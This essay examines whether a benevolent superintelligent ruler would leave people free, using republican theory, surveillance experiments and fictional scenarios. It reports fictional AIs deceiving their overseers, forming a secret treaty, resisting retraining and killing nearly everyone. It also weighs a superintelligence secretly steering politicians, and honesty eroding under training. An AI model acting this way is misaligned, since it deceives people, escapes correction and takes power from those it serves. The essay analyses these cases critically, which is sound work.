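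*The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a pseudonymous blog post, gives a first-hand account of Yudkowsky proposing the Sysop to an audience of five in about 2001, and contrasts this with his present campaign for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. He now expects a superintelligence to kill everyone. A republican who wanted a Sysop could oppose building a superintelligence for the same reason, because it is not an objection to having a benevolent master.

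### A thousand people change masters

Whether the Sysop would leave people freer overall depends on how one adds up domination. Suppose a thousand people live without effective laws, and each has five private masters, perhaps a husband, an employer, a landlord, a moneylender and a gang leader. A Sysop then takes away the private masters' power and becomes everyone's only master.

Each private master has a one-in-a-hundred chance of interfering with a given person on a given day, independently of the others. The Sysop's chance is one in a billion. There are ten basic liberties. Each private master has power over six of them, and three private masters have power over each liberty. *Range* is the number of liberties a master has power over. *Intensity* is how freely the master can use that power, on a scale from 0 to 1. The private masters score 0.5 because neighbours may object or the victim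 may run away. Nothing obstructs the Sysop, so it scores 1 on all ten liberties.

| What the rule measures | Five private masters each | One Sysop | Is the exchange a gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships of domination among the thousand | 5,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| One person's daily chance of interference | 4.9% | 0.0000001% | Yes |
| Liberties under someone's power, per person | 10 | 10 | No change |
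| Greatest intensity anyone faces | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| Intensity times range, added over all masters, per person | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| Strongest power over each liberty, added up, per person | 5 | 10 | No |
| People with the status of free persons | 0 | 0 | No change |

The number of masters is a poor measure by itself, because it ranks a slave with one owner as better off than a tenant with two bullying landlords. The probability of interference gives the clearest result, since the thousand would go from about fifty interferences a day to one every 2,700 years or so. That would satisfy Kramer, but Pettit objects separately to the power itself.

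Republicans therefore have to look at intensity and range, and the answer depends on how they combine the masters' power. Adding it up gives 5 × 6 × 0.5 = 15 for the private masters and 1 × 10 × 1 = 10 for the Sysop, so the exchange is a gain. With only three private masters, the total would be 9 and the exchange would be a loss. It is odd that adding a fourth would turn the loss into a gain. Counting only the strongest power over each liberty avoids this, but implies that someone with fifty private masters is no worse off than someone with five.

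A compromise would be to let each extra master remove half of whatever security was left. Three masters would then bring the domination of one liberty to 0.875, and of all ten to 8.75, which is still less than the Sysop's 10. On any rule of this kind, no number of private masters with partial power could add up to one with total power, so exchanging them for the Sysop is always a loss. This approach seems the most faithful to Pettit's theory, in which a master whom nothing can obstruct is the extreme case. Still, the decimals are made up, and nobody knows how to measure the intensity of domination this finely.

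The exchange also affects the former masters. Beaumont (2019) argues in *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination* that people who are stopped from dominating others lose some freedom of choice, as John Stuart Mill recognized, but do not become unfree persons. Pettit could say that a wife-beater restrained by a law that citizens control suffers interference without domination. No one controls the Sysop's rules, so the Sysop would dominate the man and his wife equally.

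### A goal or a status

Even if some rule counts the exchange as a gain, republicans can disagree about whether the gain justifies it. Pettit argued in 1997 that non-domination is a goal for a state to promote, not a constraint that it must honour in everything it does. A politician who treats peace as a goal will fight a war to prevent a longer one, while a pacifist who treats it as a constraint will not fight at all. If non-domination is a goal, putting everyone under one master is permissible, and perhaps required, when it leaves less domination overall and nothing better is available.

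Others treat non-domination as a *status* that each person is owed. Kant's innate right to freedom works like this, and republicans often write as if non-domination does too. Beaumont explains that Pettit lets protection against interference vary in breadth and depth, but also holds that a person either is or isn't free, depending on whether they have enough protection over a wide enough range of choices. Someone with one total master does not have enough, and neither does someone with five partial masters. Treating everyone equally would not make them free either, since they could all be equally unfree. Pettit quotes Cicero as saying that liberty is not liberty unless it is equal throughout, which makes equality necessary for liberty but not sufficient.

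The disagreement is sharper if fifty of the thousand already have no master. The exchange is still better under the adding rule, because total domination falls from 950 × 15 = 14,250 to 1,000 × 10 = 10,000, but the fifty see theirs rise from 0 to 10. Someone who treats non-domination only as a goal has to tell the fifty that their loss is worthwhile. They can answer that their freedom was never something to be used to reduce other people's domination. The other 950 also have a fair complaint, since they will keep their gang leaders and moneylenders if the fifty prevent the exchange.

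The status view seems right about what people are owed, but it does not follow that a rescuer should do nothing. A rich man who buys slaves from cruel owners and treats them kindly does them a great service, but he still has to free them. Similarly, a republican could accept the Sysop as a way of breaking the private masters' power, on condition that it then gave up its own power or let people control it. But the rich man may live under a law that can make him free the slaves, whereas nobody could make the Sysop meet that condition.

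### Masters that people can leave

A different objection to the exchange is that one inescapable master is worse than many escapable ones. A worker can leave a bad employer, and a subject can sometimes leave a bad king. Voltaire left Frederick's court in 1753 and got away, though Frederick's agents detained him in Frankfurt for some weeks. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks that inequalities of power are less objectionable when people can easily escape them, and that states are worrying because hardly anyone can avoid living under one state or another. The Sysop would be the only state and would govern the whole Solar System, so people would have no other state to move to.

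A defender of the Sysop can answer that people who leave one master often end up with another. Workers who can quit any job but must always have one are in this position, and a slave who could choose his owner would still be a slave. The people private masters treat worst often cannot leave at all, because they have no money, are too young or live behind a guarded border. A Sysop that gave everyone the means to live would let them leave every private relationship they had.

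The Sysop also could not let people leave its own reach, because any place beyond it could become a hell polis. A group of volunteers might go there freely, but they could then create new people who had not volunteered, and no one could come to help them. The Sysop therefore has to be inescapable to guarantee that everyone can leave a private master.

This is a strong answer to the charge that the Sysop's reach is a needless flaw, but it does not make that reach harmless. Part of the value of being able to leave is that a master may behave better for fear of losing a worker or a subject. The example's score of 0.5 for private masters already accounts for this, so treating escape as a separate advantage would count it twice. But the score leaves out the chance of outside help, such as when a battered wife goes to the police or a refugee goes to another country. People under the Sysop could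 ask it for help against a neighbour, but they would have to take complaints about the Sysop to the Sysop itself.

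## Life under an incorruptible watcher

A ruler that stops every assault before it happens has to watch everybody all the time. Yudkowsky's Sysop, for instance, could hardly disarm someone's laser without knowing what people were building. A benevolent superintelligence would presumably keep what it saw to itself, take no bribes and ignore flattery. Nobody has lived under such a ruler, so any account of how people would behave must rely on argument and on experiments with far less capable watchers.

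### What dependence does to people

Republicans have long held that a master's power harms people even when he leaves it unused. In the Roman version of this claim, which Laborde (2024) summarizes in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, the slaves of a kind master live in permanent uncertainty, so they try to anticipate his wishes, ingratiate themselves with him and lower their ambitions. Laborde's modern example is a lodger whose landlord might evict her at any time. She worries about eviction, avoids making friends nearby and keeps looking for other rooms.

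Mary Wollstonecraft described something similar in eighteenth-century marriages. According to IEET's *Freedom*, an essay on Pettit's theory, Pettit borrows her picture of wives who ingratiated themselves with husbands whose permission they needed to act. A wife who did this well might never suffer interference.

Quentin Skinner applied the argument to surveillance in an interview that the Oxford blog Politics and Spires republished after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Nothing to hide so nothing to fear?*, Skinner says that people lose liberty as soon as someone has the power to read their emails at will, even if those who hold this power promise to use it only for the common good. He adds that things get much worse once people know about the surveillance, because they may start to censor themselves.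 But Skinner has in mind watchers who are "potentially hostile". If people knew that a watcher was not hostile, they would still lose the liberty he describes, but they might not censor themselves.

Sparrow expects humans to behave like Wollstonecraft's wives even under a friendly superintelligence, because they would have "a strong incentive to pander to it". Dogs and cats work to please their owners to get fed, and people would work to please the machine to make it less likely to turn against them. They would also find it harder to make plans while worrying about how their superiors might respond. Sparrow thinks many women and employees already know what it is like to keep guessing what a powerful person wants.

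### Flattering a ruler that flattery does not move

Sparrow's prediction assumes that pandering works. It works for dogs because a pleased owner gives them food. But suppose a superintelligence allots houses by the sea to the people who need them most, and a man who wants one writes a long poem in its praise. The poem might charm a human official, but the superintelligence would know why he wrote it, and praise has no bearing on who needs a house. People would presumably learn to stop flattering the superintelligence. Carter's point that placating a master uses up a person's options would not apply either, because this ruler does not need placating.

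| What a subject does | Gain under a corruptible ruler | Gain under an incorruptible, benevolent ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters the ruler | Favours, or protection from the ruler's temper | None |
| Hides an opinion from the ruler | Escape from punishment, if the ruler does not find out | None, because the ruler knows anyway and would not punish it |
| Speaks freely | Self-respect and perhaps some influence, at the risk of punishment | Self-respect and perhaps some influence, with almost no risk |

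The word "benevolent" in the last column matters because a ruler can be incorruptible and still punish dissent. Robespierre's admirers called him the Incorruptible, and it was not safe to speak freely in front of him. People under such a ruler have a very good reason to keep quiet, and those who speak out have less chance of escaping punishment because they cannot bribe their way out.

If the ruler is incorruptible and benevolent, its subjects also escape a problem that Sparrow doesn't mention. When a king can be flattered, the people who flatter him best become powerful themselves, and everyone else has to flatter them too. The miller Arnold got help because he managed to see Frederick in person. A superintelligence could hear everyone at once, so there would be no ushers or favourites to win over.

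But people might still try to win the ruler's approval by changing themselves. A courtier can praise a king he thinks foolish and keep his own opinions, because the king sees only the performance. A person who wanted to impress a ruler that saw everything would have to become the kind of person it approved of. This would be harmless, and perhaps good for people, if the ruler approved only of things like honesty. If it had tastes in music or family life, its subjects might gradually come to share them without being asked.

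### Speaking in front of a perfect watcher

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) presents a mathematical model of when people hold back dissent. Each person would like to express a certain amount of dissent, *d*, between 0 and 1, and has a boldness, *b*, which measures how much they care about expressing it compared with avoiding punishment. The authority decides how closely to watch, how much dissent to tolerate (*t*) and how severely to punish anything beyond that (*s*).

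Suppose the authority sees everything and imposes the same penalty *s* for every offence. Someone with boldness *b* who wants to express dissent *d*, above the tolerated limit *t*, will speak out fully when *b*(*d* − *t*) is greater than *s*. Otherwise she will say only as much as the authority tolerates. For example, if her boldness is 2, her desired dissent is 0.8 and the limit is 0.3, speaking out is worth 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1 to her. She will do it if the penalty is 0.5, but will restrict herself to 0.3 if the penalty is 1.5.

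In this model, people say whatever they like under an authority that tolerates everything, however closely it watches them. Daymude and colleagues prove that an authority can silence any population by watching everything, tolerating nothing and threatening a severe enough punishment. It never has to carry out the threat, because nobody dares to offend. Neither this tyrant nor the tolerant, benevolent ruler punishes anyone, but Pettit can tell them apart because he counts a credible threat as interference.

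In the model, the benevolent ruler's subjects speak freely only if they know how tolerant the ruler is. Daymude and colleagues allow people to work from rough estimates of the authority's policies, and the model can easily be extended to include doubt about whether the tolerance is real. Suppose the woman in the example thinks there is a probability *q* that the ruler is only pretending to tolerate her and will impose the penalty *s*. She will speak out only if *q* × *s* is less than 1. A penalty above 100 would therefore silence her if *q* is one in a hundred, but it would have to exceed a billion if *q* is one in a billion. A superintelligence could do far worse things to people than fine or imprison them, so a doubt too small to matter under a human government might keep them quiet.

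The ruler's good behaviour might not remove the doubt. In one of the paper's simulations, an authority governs 100,000 people and tries to limit both dissent and the expense of punishing people. It adjusts its policy a little at a time, keeping each change that improves the overall result. It becomes more tolerant for about 250 rounds, until it allows everything. Then it becomes steadily stricter, and people censor themselves one after another, beginning with those who had the most to say. A round represents some days or weeks, so the period of growing tolerance could last for years. This authority is not benevolent, but its subjects could not have learned that from its record up to round 250. People under a new superintelligence would have similar reason not to rely too heavily on its good behaviour in the first few years.

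### Experiments on people who are watched or judged

The best-known evidence that surveillance changes behaviour comes from Wikipedia. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tracked traffic to 48 English-language articles on topics such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, matched to terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Reading the articles was legal. They received more than 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before June 2013, when stories about government surveillance broke, to about 2.25 million afterwards.

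Penney then used a statistical model to account for existing trends and Wikipedia's overall traffic, and found an immediate drop of almost 30% but no significant change in the longer-term trend. The article on Hamas distorted this result because its readership shot up during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Without that article, the immediate drop was just under 20%, and monthly views went from growing by about 30,000 a month to shrinking by about 33,000 a month. The evidence for a lasting effect therefore depends on excluding one article, though Penney had a good reason to do so.

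Penney could not use a true control group, since the disclosures might have affected anyone who went online. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, and some of the later drop could be that interest fading. Still, a drop this large at that time is hard to explain unless surveillance played some part.

It is less clear what the readers feared, and Penney discusses two theories. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer thinks people hold back because they fear legal punishment and don't trust the courts to protect the innocent. Daniel Solove, another legal scholar, adds that they fear stigma, leaks and misuse of their data. An incorruptible superintelligence would not convict innocent people or leak what anyone read. If these fears explain the fall in traffic, the readers were responding to faults that such a ruler would not have.

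Elizabeth Stoycheff's 2016 experiment is more relevant to a ruler people approve of. She studied how surveillance affects the "spiral of silence", in which people who think they are in a minority keep their political views to themselves (Wayne State, *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*). Stoycheff reminded randomly chosen participants that the government might be monitoring them online. She then showed everyone an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State and asked whether they would be willing to give their opinion. The reminder made people who thought they were in the minority less willing to speak, mainly if they considered such surveillance *necessary*.

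This result counts against the idea that approving of the watcher sets people at ease. But someone can approve of the NSA and still fear its mistakes. The spiral of silence also depends on what other people think, and a superintelligence that stopped neighbours from punishing one another for their opinions would not stop them from disapproving.

Being watched can also improve people's conduct. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026), a paper on AI recording in children's emergency care, cites a study in which clinicians cleaned their hands 3.75 times an hour when observed and 1.48 times when not. It also cites evidence that cameras change behaviour less than human observers do. Patients benefit when clinicians clean their hands, whatever the motive, but Kant thought the motive mattered. He argued in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that if God were constantly before people's eyes, they would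 obey the moral law mostly out of fear and never out of duty. Their behaviour would be correct but lifeless, like a puppet show. A superintelligence that was always watching might have a similar effect, at least on people who expected it to reward or punish them.

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies, with 13,342 participants in total, of how people behave when the judge is a machine. Most of the studies were about applying for jobs or college places. In one, people rated how they approached tasks on a scale where 7 was the most analytical. Those who had not heard about any assessment averaged 5.42, those who expected a human assessor averaged 5.60, and those who expected an AI averaged 5.85. The differences are small but could affect who gets a job. If an employer accepted only candidates who scored above 6, 27% of the participants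 would get through with an AI assessor but not with a human one.

People changed what they did as well as how they rated themselves. In another study, 1,789 people ranked eight qualities by how well each described them, knowing that their answers would decide whether they could join a paid research pool. They ranked analytical qualities higher when they thought an algorithm would judge them. The effect shrank but did not disappear when applicants heard that an AI would do the early rounds and a human would make the final decision.

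Goergen and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that AI gives more weight to analysis than to feeling or intuition. When they asked participants to consider why that belief might be wrong, the participants presented themselves much as they did to a human. When asked for reasons why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, participants presented themselves as slightly less analytical than they did to a human.

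These results support part of Sparrow's prediction, since people did try to give a powerful judge what they thought it wanted. The results also suggest that people would stop if they knew performing would gain them nothing. But participants were guessing at the machine's preferences, and people might keep guessing under a superintelligence whose reasoning they couldn't follow. In University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), de Bellis goes further: "We become what we believe AI wants to see." The studies can't establish this, because they lasted minutes or days and measured how people presented themselves. Testing it would require following people for years under the same judge.

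No experiment has given people a watcher that they knew to be benign. The evidence shows that people adapt to being watched or judged when something is at stake, as it was when the NSA was looking for enemies and hiring algorithms could reject applicants. It is still a guess that people would relax if nothing were at stake, though the experiments on beliefs about AI make it a reasonable one.

### Good reasons for bowing

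Sparrow also applies the eyeball test. He notes that AI is unlikely to have eyeballs, and that looking into its security cameras would not reassure people that it regarded them as equals. He treats the test as a way of finding out whether people *feel* dominated. He thinks this feeling will normally show whether they are dominated, since people usually have an accurate sense of their relationships.

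Pettit's own version of the test depends on good reasons, not feelings. In a note to his 2026 paper, he excludes deference meant to win someone's affection or patronage, so a person who praises the superintelligence in the hope of a gift would not fail the test. Even if Sparrow is right that humans would pander to the machine, that would not by itself show that they were unfree.

Pettit's distinction between withholding a gift and removing an option is hard to apply to a ruler that controls nearly everything. If a woman's rich neighbour declines to give her a house, she has lost nothing that was hers. If a ruler that allots all the houses gives her none, it is less clear which of the two it has done. The answer depends on what she was entitled to, and the ruler may also decide that. In such a world, most reasons to seek patronage would also be reasons to defer to power.

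Suppose, though, that the ruler does ignore flattery, and that everyone has good evidence of this and of its goodwill. Its subjects would then have no better reason for fear or deference than the neighbours of Kramer's giant. They might still defer to the ruler's *knowledge*, as people do to a good doctor's, but that isn't deference to its power. They would therefore pass the test as it is worded.

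Pettit could answer, as he could about the giant, that goodwill does not make people secure. In the 2026 paper, he allows that security need not all come from the law, since social norms, or the prospect of being slighted or ostracized, may be enough to keep richer people from using some of their powers over others. But these penalties work only if other people can impose them, and snubbing a superintelligence would not hurt it unless it happened to care what people thought of it. In that case, its own character would be restraining it.

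Laborde, citing Lovett and Pettit, describes failing the test as a possible symptom of domination, not as what makes something domination. On that view, people can be dominated without showing the symptom, so Pettit could instead grant that the ruler's subjects pass the test and still say they are dominated.

### Feeling free under a ruler

Laborde asks how far feeling unfree can contribute to being unfree. Most republicans say not at all, and Laborde agrees about cases like slavery, where one person's power over another is publicly known.

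Laborde makes an exception for cases where it is uncertain whether one person has power over another. The law formally protects a young Black man stopped by the police in the United States, but prejudice may lead other officers to cover up for one who attacks him. Whether the officer has power over him depends on who is present and what they will tolerate. In such cases, Laborde argues, people are unfree to the extent that they have *warranted* beliefs that they are unfree. Their evidence must be true and they must be able to share it, so a man who thinks that feminists dominate him does not become unfree by thinking so.

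It is unclear where a superintelligence would fit in this scheme. Laborde defines domination as subjection to another person's will, backed by laws, norms and other people's cooperation, and she sets aside Kramer's giant as a fantasy. A superintelligence would not need anyone's cooperation. If her account extends to it at all, its subjects are in the same position as the slave, because they all know that it can interfere and are unsure only whether it will. Their unfreedom would not depend on whether they felt content or anxious.

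But Laborde also says that a slave who knows his position is less free than one who doesn't, because he has to live with the uncertainty. So a superintelligence that wanted its subjects to be as free as possible would have a reason to hide. It could govern by secretly steering the decisions of elected politicians, and nobody would censor themselves or try to please it. On Kolodny's account, such a ruler might not even subordinate anyone, because subordination requires that the people involved be aware of it.

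Pettit would reject this arrangement. He says that people who discover only later that they were in someone's power will recognize that they were badly placed all along. The hidden ruler would also interfere with them by misrepresenting what their votes could do. Laborde could reply that the deception reduces their freedom more than the peace of mind increases it, which seems right.

A ruler that refused to deceive its subjects would have to let them know that they lived by its permission, and then try to convince them that it would never withdraw that permission. They would have reason to relax only if they had good evidence of its character, and almost all of that evidence would come from the ruler itself. A malevolent superintelligence waiting for a chance to act could offer the same assurances and behave just as well.

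## A superintelligence bound by a charter it cannot break

People who could not verify a ruler's character might prefer to limit the ruler's power. Prussia's lawyers tried to do this with a legal code, but the king struck out the clauses he disliked. Engineers might be able to build a superintelligence that could not remove any clause from its charter.

### Consensus-1

A well-known fictional machine of this kind appears in AI 2027 (2025), a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues about how superintelligence might arrive. In both of the scenario's endings, the United States and China replace their rival superintelligences with a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1.

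In the happier ending, American developers slow down and produce Safer-4, which has the goals they intended. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, secretly admits to Safer-4 that it cares nothing for China and wants to keep accumulating computing power and resources forever. In July 2028 the two AIs make a deal. Neither trusts the other, so they design Consensus-1, whose "primary imperative" is to enforce their treaty, even if someone later orders it not to or tries to retrain it. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries gradually install them under inspection.

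The installation is gradual so that neither side can gain by cheating. AI 2027's race ending explains that a country that broke the deal after replacing 30% of its infrastructure would have to fight that 30% as well as all of its adversary's infrastructure. Once most chips on both sides run Consensus-1, each country's own machines must find and expose any hidden data centres.

Most people in the story are wrong about what the treaty contains. The machines negotiate a "decoy" for the public, a peace agreement that gives both governments nearly everything they want. The machinery that enforces the decoy also secretly enforces the real treaty, which divides the resources of space between Safer-4 and DeepCent-2. The White House is told about both treaties, but Beijing is told only about the decoy. Around 2030 the superintelligences help to overthrow the Chinese government.

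In the race ending, both governments believe that Consensus-1 will want America, China and everyone else to flourish. But it has inherited the distorted goals of the two machines that designed it, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

Consensus-1 therefore illustrates well how a charter might bind a superintelligence, but it is a poor example of a charter that people could rely on. Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend neither ending. *Treaty-Following AI* makes the more modest proposal of AI agents that carry out their users' instructions except where doing so would breach a particular treaty. The treaty limits such an agent's other work, whereas Consensus-1's main purpose is to enforce its treaty. A ruler's charter could take either form. The fairest test of the idea is a public charter of basic liberties that a superintelligence really does keep.

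### Rules that last for millions of years

Such a charter might last a very long time. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a human can, would make it possible to preserve detailed specifications of values perfectly, far into the future. It would also, they argue, make it possible to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

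Human institutions drift because officials die and their successors read the rules differently. Engineers can copy a digital mind exactly and correct any errors in the copies, so the judge who applies a charter in the year 3000 could be identical to the one who applied it on the first day. This claim is only about what technology would allow, and it holds for a wide variety of values, so a cruel charter could last as long as a kind one.

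Later writers have mostly argued about what to call this and how to avoid doing it badly. *What is lock-in*, a post that compares definitions, includes one by Riedel. Under that definition, values are locked in when an AGI is the world's single highest decision-maker and its values never change. A superintelligent ruler with an unbreakable charter would fit this definition if the charter expressed all the ruler's values.

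Some people also worry about lock-in on a smaller scale. One commenter on *AI 2040*, a 2026 plan by Kokotajlo's team for delaying superintelligence, expects some religious believers to tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful for ever, and others to copy them. Another commenter suggests a worldwide rule against permanent commitments by people who don't know what they are giving up. A ruler that enforced this rule would protect people from their own earlier instructions, and some of them would resent that protection.

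### "Will not", "cannot want to" and "cannot"

"The ruler will never break its charter" could mean that the ruler reliably chooses to keep it, that it is unable to want to break it, or that it is unable to break it whatever it wants. Similarly, a husband who never reads his wife's diary might be honourable and always decide against it, be incapable of wanting to read it, or be unable to open the safe where it is kept.

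The treaty binds governments and Consensus-1 in different ways. A government that tried to break it would have to win a war against its own infrastructure, so after a while governments more or less cannot break it. The only safeguard against Consensus-1 breaking it is, at best, that Consensus-1 cannot want to, since nothing else is strong enough to stop it. The special chips prevent other AIs from running, but they don't prevent Consensus-1 from misbehaving.

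The same would be true of any ruler stronger than every human institution. Its builders might withhold a dangerous tool, but it could probably make the tool itself. Other machines might restrain it, but they would then share in ruling. Humans might keep a way to override it, but it would then be a weaker kind of ruler. So the strongest guarantee available for this ruler seems to be that it cannot want to break the charter.

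Sparrow thinks a machine that never wants to harm people still dominates them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. To preserve freedom, he says, the machine would have to be unable to act against humanity's interests, presumably because its design made the desire impossible. But he is not sure that something with hardwired limits on its desires would be an agent, or "genuinely" intelligent. He adds that fixed motives are risky, because the machine's fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own.

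His doubt about agency has an odd consequence because only agents can dominate. If hardwired limits stopped the ruler from being an agent, it would not dominate its subjects even if it confiscated their houses.

Luck answers that an agent can be incapable of some desires. Most people cannot want to torture an innocent child for fun, perhaps because of their biology or psychology, and nobody doubts that they are agents. Luck allows that being incapable of a large set of desires might be different. But God, on the definition Luck uses, cannot have any immoral or irrational desires, and people do not usually think this prevents God from being an agent. This answer seems right, especially since a short charter would rule out far fewer desires than perfect goodness does.

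If the ruler is an agent, though, it may still be a master. Pettit's 2026 paper supports two answers. He says that an agent dominates people if it could interfere with them should it want to, and this remains true of a ruler that cannot want to. But he also says that someone who doesn't know they have the resources to interfere strictly lacks the power to do so. If ignorance, which is a fact about the agent's mind, can remove a power, then being unable to form the desire should remove it too, and more dependably, because an ignorant agent may later learn what it can do.

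The second answer is more convincing, and it fits Pettit's older remark that an internal check is enough if it disables an agent the way a phobia does. Unlike kindness and restraint, a hardwired limit would then reduce the ruler's power over the choices it covers. But the limit would have to be complete, so the ruler must also be unable to want to edit itself, build a successor without the limit, or talk a human into removing it.

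### Following rules and answering to people

Even if the charter holds, Lovett and Pettit would disagree about whether its subjects are free. On Lovett's procedural view, reliable public rules are enough for freedom. A public charter that a superintelligence kept could meet this standard better than any government in history, because everyone could look up what the ruler may do, and applying the rules would not depend on clerks who might be bribed, tired or in a bad mood.

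The charters in AI 2027 fail even Lovett's standard. The treaty that divides up space is effective, but it is secret, and the public promise that everyone will flourish has no effect.

Pettit also requires that people control the power they live under. Luck quotes a definition by Arnold and Harris that combines the two requirements. They call power arbitrary unless effective rules or procedures reliably constrain it *and* "give A control over B's exercise of that power". Without the control requirement, their definition is close to Lovett's view.

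A charter could satisfy Lovett's account of non-domination but not Pettit's. It might, for example, require everyone to be indoors by midnight. The ruler publishes the rule and enforces it on everyone without exception for five hundred years, though hardly anyone sees the point of it and nobody can change it. People can plan around the curfew, and they don't have to please anyone to be treated like their neighbours, so on Lovett's view the ruler's power to enforce it is not arbitrary. Pettit would object that people have no control over that power.

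Lovett's view has trouble with rules that are predictable but vicious. A charter might assign one person in ten, by lot, to serve the other nine, and regulate the servants' hours and meals in detail. Lovett's defenders can say that this is unjust for reasons other than domination, but it is awkward that his theory implies the servants are hardly dominated.

Pettit's view has a different difficulty. If the people who wrote the curfew are dead and the ruler must enforce it, it is hard to say who has power to interfere *at will*. By the wording of the 2026 paper, perhaps nobody dominates the people indoors. By the 2012 wording, about "uncontrolled interference", the ruler does, because its subjects do not control its interference. The older wording seems closer to what Pettit wants, since he would be unlikely to call people self-governing just because their rulers had died. Those who wrote the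 curfew may have been masters of another kind while they lived. The problem would be serious only if a charter could settle every decision in advance.

### Keeping people in, singling them out and choosing the laws

Pettit distinguishes three kinds of power by which a state can dominate its citizens. *Corralling* power lets it force people to live within its borders or stop them from leaving. *Discriminatory* power lets it deal with individuals as it likes, without treating like cases alike. *Discretionary* power lets it choose which laws to impose on everyone. He thinks a constitution can deal with all three, provided the people themselves uphold it.

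A charter could easily guarantee that anyone may move anywhere. But if the ruler governs the whole world, people could leave any country but not its rule. Pettit argues that having to live under some state does not show that any state has corralling power, because history has left nowhere else to live. That excuse is weaker for a ruler that would stop people from setting up on their own. A reader's comment on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, another scenario with a Consensus-1, describes Consensus-1 using robotic police to enforce property rights in space.

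A superintelligence bound by a charter would do better against discriminatory power, because a single mind could apply one rule to everyone, whereas thousands of human judges inevitably treat some similar cases differently. But Pettit thinks the rule of law probably needs divided authorities that check each other, and at the least an independent judiciary. The ruler could appoint copies of itself as judges, but they would tend to share its mistakes. A rule worded to apply to everyone can also still discriminate. For example, a ban on drumming after dark matters only to people whose festivals involve it.

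Discretionary power is the hardest for a charter to remove in a way that helps its subjects. If the charter fixes every law, neither the ruler nor the people have any discretion. If it fixes only some laws, the ruler chooses the rest. For example, somebody has to decide where to build a prison, which is Pettit's example of the tough-luck test. The decision passes if the system, working properly and without any ill will towards the neighbours, would still have put the prison there.

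Pettit means this as a test of a system of popular control that people share in equally, so a benevolent ruler does not pass it merely by having no ill will towards anyone. The neighbours of the ruler's prison have no such system, and can only tell themselves that the ruler is nice.

A possible compromise is to leave ordinary laws to humans. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander explains how Kokotajlo's team would divide government once people were very certain that their AIs were fully aligned. The AIs would take over a "sovereignty layer", including the final say over nuclear weapons, and humans would keep a "policy layer" of day-to-day decisions. If a president attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear launch, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse.

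This leaves people much more discretion than a ruler that writes all the laws. But Astral Codex Ten describes the AIs as continuing "to let humans run the policy layer", and a republican will object to the word "let". To turn the permission into a right, a charter would have to make the AIs unable to want to take over policy. It would also have to define what counts as policy, because a president may see a trade dispute as policy when the AI that controls the missiles sees it as the beginning of a war.

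### A guarantee of free speech

Suppose the charter forbids the ruler to stop anyone from speaking or to punish anyone for it. This rule is meant to give people more than the permission Pettit's indulgent employer gives the staff.

The ruler will soon have to interpret the charter's free speech clause. Suppose a biologist wants to publish instructions for making a deadly virus, a man is spreading lies about his neighbour's restaurant, and a woman wants to address the street through a loudspeaker at three in the morning. No legal system protects all of this. Pettit says that constitutions and statutes can specify the basic liberties only rather abstractly, so judges have to keep interpreting them. If the ruler is the judge, it decides how much freedom of speech there is.

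Even prohibitions that sound simple leave much to the interpreter. *AI 2040* includes bans on torture and slavery in space settlements, but concedes that a superintelligence may need "non-trivial reflection" to find their limits. One puzzle is what counts as a bad experience. A member of the *AI 2040* team says in reply to a critic that the AIs might be philosophically competent enough to solve almost all such problems, though making them that competent could be very difficult. But the AIs' competence would not give people control over the answers if nobody could contest them.

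An unbreakable charter also binds the ruler only to the clause as the ruler understands it, and that understanding could shift. The AI 2027 race ending describes training that gradually changes what an AI means by "honest", until it no longer counts convenient phrasing as a lie and still calls itself honest. In the scenario, this happens because lying helps the AI succeed at its tasks, but kindness could have a similar effect. A ruler that cared about a bullied teenager would have a decent motive for deciding that cruel messages are not "speech". After ten thousand such decisions, each considerate and well argued, the clause might protect little except pleasant speech.

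The charter might deal with the virus separately, by letting the ruler suspend the clause in an emergency. Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who later joined the Nazi party, wrote in 1922 that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. Germany's constitution at the time let the president suspend free speech and several other rights in an emergency. President Hindenburg did so in February 1933, the day after the Reichstag fire, and the decree stayed in force until 1945, although parliament had the right to revoke it.

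An unbreakable charter could do better by ending every suspension of free speech after thirty days unless a popular vote renewed it. A ruler that could not want to break this rule would restore free speech on the thirty-first day. But the ruler would still decide when an emergency had begun, and the voters would depend on it for most of what they knew about the danger.

Leaving out the emergency power also has a drawback. If the instructions for the virus counted as protected speech, the ruler would have to let the biologist publish them. It might then have to watch everyone who read them, so people would keep their freedom of speech but lose a good deal of privacy.

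### What a proof would prove

Mathematics might help with some of this. Astral Codex Ten describes a best case in which people replace today's AI with a more mathematical kind and prove that it is aligned, or at least that it will accept correction. People already use machine-checked proofs to verify properties of software. In 2009, an Australian team proved that the code of seL4, the core of a small operating system, meets its specification. A computer program checks every step of such a proof, so readers don't need to trust the people or machines that wrote it.

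A proof that the ruler could not want to break a particular rule would be a great advance, because its subjects would no longer have to judge its character from its assurances and good behaviour.

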